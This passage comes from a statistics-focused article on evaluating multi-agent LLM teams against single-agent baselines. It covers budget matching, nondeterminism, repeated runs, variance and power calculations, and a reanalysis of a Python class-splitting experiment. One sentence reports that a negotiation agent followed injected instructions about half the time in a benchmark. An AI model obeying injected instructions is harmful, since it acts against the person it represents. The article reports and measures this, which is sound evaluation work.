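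An experimenter should choose the measure before seeing the results and publish all four scores, so that readers can calculate the other measures. The experimenter can avoid most of the problem by choosing tasks on which the team and the single agent score about equally well when the instructions are clear, provided that neither score is so close to 0% or 100% that it has little room to change.

### Equal budgets

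A team usually spends more than a single agent. Suppose K agents each answer a question, then read each other's latest answers and try again, for T rounds in total. PACE expresses the cost as the number of single attempts that would use the same number of tokens:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. The first term counts the agents' own attempts, and the second counts the answers they read from each other. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate costs as much as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 single attempts. Comparing it with one attempt therefore mixes the effect of discussion with that of spending 20 times as much.

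The experimenter could match thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts or the use of tools. Since no comparison can match all six, PACE asks the experimenter to choose in advance and then applies a simple rule:

- If the baseline uses no more than the team and scores at least as well, it rules out an advantage for the team at that budget.
- If the baseline uses at least as much as the team and scores worse, the team has an advantage over that baseline.
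- Otherwise, the comparison settles nothing.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine studies, including a debate experiment by Choi and colleagues (2025). In that experiment, one attempt by a single agent was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a five-agent debate was right 71.5% of the time. But a vote over the five agents' first answers, before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time. The vote used only part of the debate's budget, so this result rules out a benefit from the discussion. Across the nine studies, teams had beaten a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these advantages disappeared when the baseline could make several attempts.

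Voting works when answers can match exactly. Twenty lunch orders or computer programs may all differ, so a checking program or another model call has to pick the best one. If a model reads all the drafts before choosing, PACE already counts that as a minimal form of communication.

### One agent with the same number of thinking tokens

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, April 2026) compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that required combining several facts. All worked under the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right 41.8% of the time, averaged over four models and two question sets, and the best team design, a debate, was right 38.8% of the time. With 5,000 tokens, they were almost equal, at 42.7% and 42.0%. Teams did clearly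 better only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. If C is all the information a single agent has, M the messages that a team derives from it and Y the right answer, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises, so an agent that makes perfect use of C can do at least as well as one that sees only M. The weak point is the assumption of perfect use, because real models overlook things in long or confusing texts. The argument also requires that one agent may see everything, which is impossible if the facts are confidential.

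To test the first limit, the researchers damaged the context given to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones, the single agent did better than a team working in sequence, but at 70% the team did clearly better. When they only added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead, so a cluttered context alone did not give this team an advantage.

The experiment limited the number of thinking tokens but did not require agents to use them all. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly 220 to 290 tokens as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a sequential team. Under the rule in PACE, the team's higher token use makes the single agent's wins more convincing and the team's wins less so.

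Systems that use the same number of reasoning tokens also don't necessarily cost the same to run. Kim and colleagues matched the total number of reasoning tokens, but single agents averaged 7.2 turns, while teams that combined a lead agent with direct messages averaged 44.3. The model normally has to reread its context on each additional turn.

### Paying for a team or for more effort

In October 2026, Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* had agents build 50 web applications, scored each application by the share of tests it passed, and measured costs in dollars. A lead agent could give parts of the work to as many as five others at once. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons.

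| Model and effort | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% for $1.22 | 84.9% for $3.07 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% for $4.82 | 90.4% for $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% for $4.08 | 91.2% for $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% for $23.77 | 93.2% for $122 |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much per application, mostly because every call resent the agent's context to the model. Only the 7.3-point gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. Vals AI ran each setup once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

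The significant gain still doesn't show that a team was the best use of the money, because the single agent at the same effort cost less than half as much. A fair comparison needs a single Sol agent that also costs $3.07. Linear interpolation between the single agent's scores at medium and maximum effort gives an estimate of about 83.5%, which is 1.4 points below the team. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the returns from extra effort are unlikely to be linear.

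A buyer can also switch models. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored slightly higher than Sol's maximum-effort team for less than half the price. This comparison matters for deciding whether to use Sol's agents, but it doesn't measure how well they coordinated.

### Where teams do better

Kim and colleagues' financial tasks suit a team because agents can study company filings, news and operations at the same time. But making an item in Minecraft might take three steps in a fixed order. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check materials that every agent could already see. In Liu and colleagues' household tasks, most models also gained from a second agent when the work could proceed in parallel, and weak and mid-level models gained the most.

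Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent scored above about 45%. However, they measured gains relative to the single agent's score, so a low starting score makes large gains easier. Sol's medium-effort team improved on a single agent that already scored 77.6%, although the team had a larger budget.

Very long tasks may be another exception. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which models the drawbacks of long contexts and of passing work between agents, contrasts Tran and Kiela's argument with research on splitting up long tasks. In one case, researchers completed a million-step task without an error by giving each model call only a single step. An agent that had to carry the whole history would have had an overloaded context, a problem that the information argument's assumptions exclude.

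A team can also save time. Sol's maximum-effort team finished an application in a median of 27.6 minutes, compared with 38.4 for the single agent. Opus teams were slower than single agents because the lead mostly assigned work in successive waves. At maximum effort, they took 174 minutes, compared with 75 for the single agent.

Some apparent improvements only trade one kind of error for another. *The More the Better?* (2026) tested teams on finding defects in financial documents. With three of the four models, teams caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the hidden defects, but they raised more false alarms with all four. When both kinds of error counted equally, accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, although the teams used more than twice as many tokens. A single agent told to flag anything doubtful might make the same trade with fewer tokens, so it would be a useful additional baseline.

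## Repeated runs, seeds and the number of scenarios

The difference in score between a team and its baseline may shrink or disappear when the experimenter repeats the runs or uses other scenarios. A team's score can change for five reasons even if the models, prompts and tools stay the same.

| Source of variation | Example from the lunch order | Can a seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of scenarios | A different set of caterers and prices | Yes, if a program draws the scenarios |
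| Sampling of model output | An agent proposes another caterer first | Only if the rest of the computation is identical |
| The provider's servers | The server handles the request along with more or fewer others | No |
| Order in which agents act | The agent that wants a low price speaks first | Yes, if the harness draws the order; no, if the fastest reply goes first |
| The judge | A language model accepts a reply that it rejected last time | Same limits as for the agents' own output |

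"Three seeds" can mean three scenarios, three samples of model output on one scenario, or both. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four agents each ran one company in a supply chain. The seeds fixed the customers' demand but not the agents' replies. Experimenters should report what each seed controls.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the temperature setting controls how the software picks one. At temperatures above 0, the software draws a token at random, and reusing the same seed can reproduce the draws. At 0, it always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical replies.

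In practice, a model often gives different replies to the same request, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen3 model at temperature 0 produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave a physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

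The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. A tiny difference can reverse the ranking of two almost equally probable tokens, and all later text builds on the chosen token. When the engineers kept the order of additions the same for any number of requests, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, keeping the order the same increased the time from 26 seconds to 42.

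Hardware can also change a model's outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs at temperature 0 changed with the type and number of graphics processors, and that this variation almost disappeared with more precise, 32-bit arithmetic.

An agent's behavior also depends on its environment. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that fixing the seed doesn't stop a webpage from changing or a tool from timing out. An experimenter can replace live tools with recorded replies, but only for requests that the recording covers.

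### 60,000 runs of coding agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much the scores of single agents vary. They tested all 12 combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, running each ten times on 500 software repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviations, which depend less on the number of runs than a range does, were 0.7 to 1.8 points. If researchers run an old and a new agent once each, an improvement of 2 or 3 points may just be luck.

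Setting the temperature to 0 changed the agents' performance without reducing the variation. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise for this reason, and because it can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't average out.

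In one repair task, a small difference between two runs led to different outcomes. Both runs used Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 and produced the same first 93 tokens. The first run then looked for a particular class in the code, searched a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place. The second checked the source code more generally, searched the whole folder and solved the task.

### At least one success, or success every time

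Repeated runs also make it possible to measure reliability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose an agent has m runs on each scenario and succeeds in c_i of them on scenario i. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimates are

pass@k = average over scenarios of 1 − C(m − c_i, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = average over scenarios of C(c_i, k) / C(m, k).

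A scenario with 4 successes in 10 runs has 45 possible pairs of runs. Fifteen pairs contain no success and six contain two, so pass@2 is 1 − 15/45 = 67% and pass^2 is 6/45 = 13%.

In Bjarnason and colleagues' other harness, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard, that pass@1 would have implied a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

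Pass@k is the right measure when someone can pick out a good attempt and discard the others, as with a program that has reliable tests. A team of agents that books appointments or places orders usually can't take back its first attempt, so pass@1 and pass^k are more relevant. The pass@3 scores that Pu and colleagues reported for incomplete instructions give full credit to an agent that guesses right once in three runs.

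### Measured variation in teams

In Amar's supply chain, a retailer orders from a distributor, which orders from a factory, which orders from a supplier. The main measure is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. Amar twice ran the version with a fire at the supplier's plant, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with the same seeds and settings. No call to the model failed in either round.

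| Company | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 11.0 → 13.6 | 6.3 → 8.5 | 14.2 → 14.3 |
| Distributor | 10.5 → 65.2 | 5.9 → 36.6 | 14.2 → 13.7 |
| Factory | 88.6 → 132.6 | 6.9 → 113.4 | 83.1 → 52.2 |
| Supplier | 8.0 → 134.2 | 6.6 → 94.2 | 94.2 → 28.0 |

The retailer's figures hardly changed, but the supplier's changed by a factor of up to 17, because each company reacts to the orders of the one before it. In the second round, the fire seemed to raise the factory's average from 17.1 to 99.4. In the first round, the average was 63.6 without the fire and 59.5 with it, although some calls had failed in the games without a fire. Three seeds were too few to measure the fire's effect. However, a ratio of variances over 12 periods is unusually volatile, and a success rate would probably have changed less.

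In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 8 of 288 calls to Luna failed for technical reasons. The software recorded each failure as an order of zero and a broken rule, so the failures looked like decisions by the agent. Amar now counts failed calls separately.

Other teams' average scores have been about as stable as those of single agents. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain on a person's behalf. For the two rerun models, the main success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points over three seeds. But one of them followed injected instructions 57%, 46% and 47% of the time, a measure that is based on fewer cases.

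*CausalOdyssey* (2026) includes an accidental test of the same kind. One agent ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, and other agents check and explain the result. The researchers removed the later agents one at a time. These agents could not affect the ranking, but the share of 624 patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 points because each test reran the ranking agent. A reader unaware of the reruns could conclude from the 2.4-point change that the agent that writes the explanation made the diagnoses worse.

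A team's decisions can be perfectly repeatable and still change when the input is slightly reworded. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five agents discuss 12 policy scenarios for 20 rounds each. On hardware the researchers fully controlled, repeated runs were identical. The researchers then prepared 20 versions of each scenario with the same facts and options but slightly different phrasing or formatting, and the committees often reached different decisions. Judgements made independently were often less sensitive to the wording. Testing a few rewordings of each scenario can therefore reveal sensitivity that exact reruns would miss.

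The order in which agents speak can shift the average result as well as add noise. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) formed teams from two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. With the same questions and rules, teams were less accurate when the stronger agent spoke last. In the scheduling tasks of Zou and colleagues, the agent that spoke first gave up more privacy than the others (4.71 compared with 3.78 on their scale), but the order had little effect on the cost of the timetable. An experimenter can rotate the order so that each agent goes first equally often, or keep one order and limit the conclusions to it.

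Having the judge score the same transcripts again is an easy way to measure how much noise it adds. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests single agents that use tools and images, judging fixed transcripts three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points for two models. Three complete reruns gave 1.21 and 0.70. Three repetitions are too few to show whether rescoring or rerunning varies more, but the judge evidently contributed much of the noise. Averaging several judgements of each transcript would reduce the judge's noise and usually costs less than new runs.

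### The variance of an average score

Suppose an experimenter draws N scenarios at random and runs each of them m times. The score of run j on scenario i is

Y_ij = μ + s_i + e_ij,

where μ is the average over all the scenarios that the experimenter could have drawn, s_i is how much easier or harder scenario i is than the average, and e_ij is the luck of a single run. Let B be the variance of s_i, between scenarios, and W the average variance of e_ij, within a scenario.

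Averaging the m runs of one scenario divides the variance due to luck by m but leaves s_i as it was, so the scenario's average has variance B + W/m. Averaging over N independent scenarios divides this by N:

variance of the mean = B/N + W/(Nm).

The standard error is the square root of this variance. For example, B = 0.09 and W = 0.1225 would fit a team that passes about 69% of its runs and whose success rates across scenarios have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

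| Scenarios (N) | Runs of each (m) | Total runs | B/N | W/(Nm) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 0.00300 | 0.00082 | 6.2 points |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 0.00300 | 0.00020 | 5.7 points |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 0.00075 | 0.00020 | 3.1 points |

Running the same 30 scenarios four times as often reduces the error by only half a point, and even an unlimited number of runs would leave an error of 5.5 points. Spending the same 600 runs on 120 scenarios instead cuts the error in half. Paliskara and colleagues usually run each of about 25 scenarios 20 times. This measures how teams do on those scenarios precisely, but gives a much less precise estimate of how they would do on similar ones.

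### What reruns of the same scenarios can't show

Suppose the experimenter runs the 30 scenarios with five seeds and calculates the standard error from the spread of the five total scores. All five totals come from the same scenarios, so the s_i don't change and B has no effect on the spread. The calculated standard error will be about 2.9 points, less than half the true 6.2.

The smaller error figure is correct if the question is only how well the team does on these 30 scenarios. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, the expected performance on similar questions outside the benchmark. A claim that ambiguous budgets harm teams is about scenarios in general, so it needs the larger error figure.

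The total scores from five runs are a poor basis even for estimating the noise between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends calculating the variance between runs separately for each question and then averaging. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, estimates based on the totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates made this way. The per-question method assumes that noise is independent between questions, which may not hold if a server problem affects a whole run.

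Treating the 150 runs as independent data points is also a mistake. Five runs of an impossible scenario all fail, so they provide little more information than one. The usual formula would give a standard error of √(0.2125/150) = 3.8 points instead of 6.2. With 600 runs on the same 30 scenarios, it would give 1.9 instead of 5.7. Averaging the runs of each scenario first, then dividing the standard deviation of the 30 averages by √30, corrects this and gives a standard error that includes both B and W.

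Scenarios can also be related to each other. Miller gives the example of a reading test with several questions about each passage. Clustered standard errors, which treat each passage as a unit, were three times as large as standard errors that ignored the grouping. The 600 workplace rounds of Lai and colleagues include 30 from each outline. If two rounds from the same outline have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of 1 + 29ρ. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes this factor 3.9, so the 600 rounds would give about as much precision as 154 independent ones.

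The bootstrap is another option. It draws many new samples from the data, each made up of whole scenarios with all their runs, and measures how much the result varies among them. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of opinions in groups of agents, draws from 36 combinations of model, topic and seed in this way. It warns that its intervals are probably too narrow because combinations that differ only in their seed are not independent. Because the study has only four topics, conclusions about new topics are even less certain than those intervals suggest.

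### Comparing conditions on the same scenarios

A team and its baseline should attempt the same scenarios. If some scenarios are hard for both, that shared difficulty cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one score from the other within each scenario. The variance of the average difference is

(V + W_1/m + W_2/m) / N,

where W_1 and W_2 are the variances within scenarios for the two conditions, and V is the variance between scenarios of the true difference. V equals B_1 + B_2 minus twice the covariance of the two conditions' scenario averages.

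If both conditions have the B and W from the table above, and their scenario averages have a correlation of 0.8, V is 0.036. When both conditions use the same 30 scenarios, with five runs of each, the standard error of the difference is 5.3 points. It would be 8.7 points if each condition had its own 30 scenarios.

Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful, because it removes much of the variation between scenarios but none of the randomness from sampling. Wang found that for most pairs of language models, the noise from sampling is larger than the noise from the choice of questions once the comparison is paired. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of single attempts can typically detect a difference of 11 points. Pairing alone or averaging over repeated runs alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Pairing will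 help less if different scenarios are hard for a team and for a single agent.

Using the same sampling seed for both conditions adds little, because the agents receive different text and their output soon diverges. Alternating between the conditions during the experiment is more useful, because a slow server or an unannounced change to the model then affects both.

The extra harm to a team, defined in the previous section, combines four scores, so random variation between runs enters four times. With W = 0.1225, 30 scenarios and five runs of each, this variation alone gives a standard error of 5.7 points, even if the harm is the same in every scenario. The experiment could reliably detect only an extra harm of about 16 points or more. It would probably miss the effect in the invented lunch example, which was 5 points in the other direction.

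### Choosing the numbers before starting

A power analysis calculates how large an experiment must be to detect an effect of a given size. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If both conditions have the same W, Miller's formula becomes

N = 7.85 × (V + 2W/m) / δ².

With V = 0.036 and W = 0.1225, detecting a difference of 10 points requires:

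| Runs per scenario and condition | Scenarios | Total runs, both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 221 | 442 |
| 2 | 125 | 500 |
| 5 | 67 | 670 |
| 20 | 38 | 1,520 |

Running each scenario once needs the fewest runs in total, but it doesn't allow an estimate of W or pass^k. Scenarios also cost money to write and check. If a new scenario costs c times as much as one run in each condition, the cheapest design uses roughly m = √(c × 2W/V) runs per scenario, which is about 5 when c = 4.

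The experimenter can estimate V and W in a pilot with a few runs of perhaps 20 scenarios. W is the average variance within a scenario. V is the variance of the scenario differences minus 2W/m, because chance variation between runs also adds to that variance. Estimates from so few scenarios are rough, so the main experiment should be somewhat larger than the formula gives. The experimenter should decide in advance how to treat failed calls, and shouldn't keep adding runs until a difference becomes significant, which raises the risk of a false alarm.

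Bjarnason and colleagues give a simpler table. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 complete runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. These numbers apply only to the 500 tasks in their benchmark. For DeepSWE-preview, which has a pass@1 of 34.4%, their figures imply that B and W are both about 0.11. The estimate of its expected score on new tasks of the same kind would therefore have a standard error of 1.5 points even after unlimited runs.

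Official advice is more general. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of government bodies that includes the US, the UK and the EU, advises evaluators to balance statistical power against cost when choosing the number of test items and trials. It does not cover agent evaluations, but notes that many of its practices apply to them.

### Small samples

Most of the formulas above assume that an average over scenarios roughly follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that error bars based on this assumption are usually much too small when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. Many team evaluations have fewer than 100 scenarios.

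The problem is most obvious when a team passes or fails every scenario. If a team passes all 10 of its scenarios, run once each, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true success rate were certainly 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, among others. For the same 10 passes, a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely gives a 95% interval from 72% to almost 100%.

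For averages that are not close to 0% or 100%, using the t-distribution widens the interval slightly. With 30 scenarios, the multiplier for the standard error rises from 1.96 to 2.05, so a standard error of 6.2 points gives a margin of error of about 12.7 points. NIST also recommends considering mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system. These can give narrower intervals, but they rest on more assumptions, which are hard to check with few scenarios.

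### Many comparisons

An experiment with five arrangements of agents allows 10 pairwise comparisons. If the arrangements don't differ and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one comparison will appear significant at the 5% level is 40%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, offers two standard corrections and applies them to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

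Holm's method limits the risk of even one false alarm. With four comparisons, it checks the smallest p-value against 0.05/4, the next against 0.05/3, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is at most 0.05 × rank/4, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

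| p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| 0.200 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Only the first result is significant under Holm's method, while the first three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm's method suits a few comparisons that each support a firm conclusion, and Benjamini–Hochberg is better for a broad search for effects worth testing again. An experimenter who names one main comparison in advance, such as the team against the coordinator with ambiguous instructions, can test it at the full 5% level and correct only the others.

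## One experiment examined from start to finish

The Python experiment from the first section, reported in Chacón Sartori's *The Specification Gap* (March 2026), combines graded instructions, opposed preferences, a single-agent baseline and repeated runs. Two agents each write half of a class from progressively shorter descriptions, and a single agent writes the same class alone. The experiment is small, and its prompts and some of its output are public, so a reader can check how well the results support the conclusions.

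### Two halves of one class

A method is a function that belongs to a Python class, and the constructor is the method that sets up its stored data. *ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 100 handwritten classes, with an average of 33 tests each. Chacón Sartori based the experiment's 51 tasks, called AmbigClass, on this set.

One of the classes, AssessmentSystem, keeps student records and has six methods and 31 tests. At the fullest of the four levels, the agent reads that the method "add_student" adds the student to the "self.students dict", and it sees an example of a complete record. At the barest level, it sees only the names of the methods and their parameters. The two levels in between leave out part of the detail.

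"Dict" is short for dictionary, which stores each record under a key, such as the student's name, so a program can look it up directly. A list stores records in order, and a program has to search through them. One agent had instructions to store collections as lists, and the other had instructions to store them as dictionaries. Neither agent saw the other's code or the real constructor, so each wrote its own constructor.

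A program then joined the two halves without help from a model. If the joined class sets up the student records as a list, the other agent's code crashes when it tries to look up a student by name. The score is the average share of tests that the joined code passes. The single agent was not assigned a preference.

### The same loss in points, a larger loss in proportion

Chacón Sartori ran the experiment once with Claude Sonnet 4 and three times with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The Haiku runs used 50 tasks. Gaps are in percentage points.

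| Description | Sonnet: single | Sonnet: team | Gap | Haiku: single | Haiku: team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30.4 | 86.6% | 61.1% | 25.5 |
| Some detail removed | 77.8% | 43.0% | 34.8 | 75.5% | 36.7% | 38.8 |
| More detail removed | 66.0% | 36.5% | 29.5 | 66.8% | 31.8% | 35.0 |
| Names and parameters only | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31.2 | 55.2% | 25.4% | 29.8 |

Chacón Sartori concludes that the single agent "degrades more gracefully" than the team. With Sonnet, this is true of proportional losses, since the single agent lost 37% of its score and the team lost 58%. But the losses in points were nearly equal, with the single agent falling 32.8 points (from 88.6 to 55.8) and the team 33.6 (from 58.2 to 24.6).

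With Haiku, the team lost 4.3 points more than the single agent between the fullest level of detail and the barest. Most of the team's loss came at the first step, where it lost 24 points and the single agent lost 11. The gap then narrowed, so less detail did not always mean a larger gap.

The team's average varied little across the three Haiku runs, with a standard deviation below 2 points at every level. Scores on single tasks varied much more, with standard deviations of up to 51 points. A task would have a standard deviation of 51 if the team passed none of its tests in two runs and 88% in the third. The averages varied less because these swings largely cancel out over 50 tasks.

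Stable averages on the same tasks don't show how the agents would do on other classes. The gap between single agent and team had a standard deviation of 27 to 43 points across tasks, so with 51 tasks the standard error of the average gap is about 4 to 6 points. A gap of 30 points is far too large to be due to chance, but an extra harm of 0.8 or 4.3 points could easily be.

Chacón Sartori claims that incomplete specifications reliably reveal a coordination penalty, but does not claim an exact effect size, because both models belong to one family and all the code is in Python.

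### Showing everyone the constructor

Only the single agent saw the constructor in the main experiment, which gave it a direct hint about the data. If the constructor contains "self.students = {}", the records belong in a dictionary, however short the rest of the description is. To measure the advantage, Chacón Sartori ran single agents and teams both with and without the constructor on 50 tasks. The average scores over all four levels were:

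| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden | Effect of hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.3% | 61.1% | 11.2 points |
| Team | 56.6% | 41.2% | 15.3 points |
| Effect of using a team | 15.7 points | 19.8 points | |

Chacón Sartori calls the loss from dividing the work (15.7 to 19.8 points) the coordination effect and the loss from hiding the constructor (11.2 to 15.3 points) the information effect, and concludes that coordination is the larger factor. How much larger depends on which change is made first. A team that can't see the constructor scores 31 points lower than a single agent that can. Dividing the work first lowers the score by 15.7 points, and then hiding the constructor lowers it by another 15.3, so the two effects are almost equal. In the other order, hiding the constructor lowers the score by 11.2 points and dividing the work lowers it by another 19.8.

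The paper's summary gives the smaller figure for each of the two effects, 16 and 11 points, which add up to only 27. The other 4 points arise because hiding the constructor hurts a team more than it hurts a single agent.

When everyone could see the constructor, the single agent's score fell from 88.4% to 56.5% as the description shrank, and the team's fell from 70.8% to 43.5%. The team lost fewer points than the single agent, 27.3 compared with 31.9, but almost the same share of its starting score, 39% compared with 36%. When the constructor was hidden from everyone, the team again lost slightly fewer points, 34.4 compared with 36.3, but a larger share of its starting score, 58% compared with 45%.

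These comparisons are fairer than the main one, and they give little reason to think that vague descriptions especially harm teams. When everyone could see how the class stored its data, shortening the description hurt both arrangements about equally. The team did worse at every level, but for reasons that depended little on the description's length.

### The preferences that only the team had

One of those reasons could be the instruction to use lists or dictionaries, which only the team's agents received. The measured coordination effect therefore reflects both the division of work and the imposed preferences.

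At the fullest level, the preference can contradict the description. The agent that prefers lists reads that student records belong in a dictionary, so it has to disobey one of the two instructions. The same problem arises when the constructor is visible, because the agent is instructed to keep the constructor exactly as it is, with its dictionary, and also to store collections as lists. A single agent with these instructions might fail too, even without a partner.

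The number of mismatches fits this explanation. A program compared the two halves and found an average of 1.3 structural conflicts per task with the constructor hidden and 0.6 with it visible. The average with the constructor visible was the same at all four levels of description. If missing detail had caused these remaining conflicts, they should have become more common as the descriptions became less detailed.

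Chacón Sartori argues that the opposed preferences are realistic because developers give agents different system prompts or reuse prompts from old projects, and because models learn from code in different styles. Lists and dictionaries were convenient because a program can detect the clash between them. The argument for realism is a good reason to study opposed preferences, and the experiment does show that they can do a lot of damage.

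The other part of the defence is weaker. The team still scored 15.7 points lower with the constructor visible, and Chacón Sartori argues from this that the gap is "a property of independent generation itself". But the agents in that test still had opposed preferences, which may have contributed to the gap. The analysis of single tasks also suggests that the preferences mattered, because the number of methods in a class didn't predict the size of the gap, and the easy tasks were those where the choice between lists and dictionaries made no difference.

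A team without imposed preferences would separate the two causes, but the experiment has no such team. Every team prompt in the appendix includes a preference, and the only agents without one work alone.

The single agent also ran at temperature 0, while the team's agents ran at 0.7. Chacón Sartori doesn't list this difference among the threats to validity. The more random setting may have lowered the team's scores, but this isn't certain, because one of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested did 11 points worse at temperature 0 than at its recommended setting.

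### Separate work without opposed preferences

Other experiments have divided programming work without imposing a style. Du and colleagues had models write the methods of a class one at a time and then assembled the results. For each method, the model saw the constructor and the other methods' names and parameters, but not their code. GPT-4 solved 6 to 9 percentage points more classes when it wrote the whole class at once than when it wrote method by method, whether or not it could see the code of the methods it had already written. Most of the weaker models did better method by method. The models date from 2023, but the result shows that writing the parts separately doesn't always cause a loss as large as 30 points.

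Newer models can lose much more when the work is split. In *ClassEval-Pro*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 300 longer classes with about nine methods each. The best model solved 45.6% of them when writing each class in one piece. When the models wrote all the methods separately, success fell to as little as 1.3%. Here a class counts as solved only if it passes every test, and nine separately written methods have many more chances to go wrong than two halves do.

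The closest comparison comes from a benchmark of changes to real software. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests whose results had to work together, such as a function that returns data and another that uses it. Neither agent knew about the other, and no style was imposed on either. With Claude Opus 4.8, a single agent given both requests succeeded on 86% of 35 tasks, while the pairs succeeded on 57%.

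That gap of 29 points is almost the same as the one in *The Specification Gap*, so opposed preferences aren't necessary for a large loss. However, the tasks were not typical, because Mediratta and colleagues kept only those in which neither agent's change could pass the joint test alone. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary programming work, which often divides into independent parts.

### What a failed test can mean

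A team's code can fail even if its two halves fit together. ClassEval's tests check a class's stored data as well as the results of its methods. In a vending-machine class, for example, a test sets the inventory to a dictionary, buys a can of Coke and checks that the dictionary now shows one fewer can. If both agents had stored the inventory as a list, their code would have fit together but failed this test.

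Agents without imposed preferences may often agree on behaviour that the tests reject. In *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a lecture example from UT Austin, six agents implemented the same vague description of a program that limits how many requests a user can make. All six accepted requests with a cost of zero, although the program was supposed to reject them. A neutral team on the AmbigClass tasks might therefore clash less than the list-and-dictionary team but still fail many tests.

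Chacón Sartori accepts that tests can fail for reasons unrelated to coordination, and so looks for agreement between several measures. One is the program that detects structural conflicts. At the barest level it flagged 30 tasks, and in 29 of them the joined code passed fewer than half of its tests, a precision of 96.7%.

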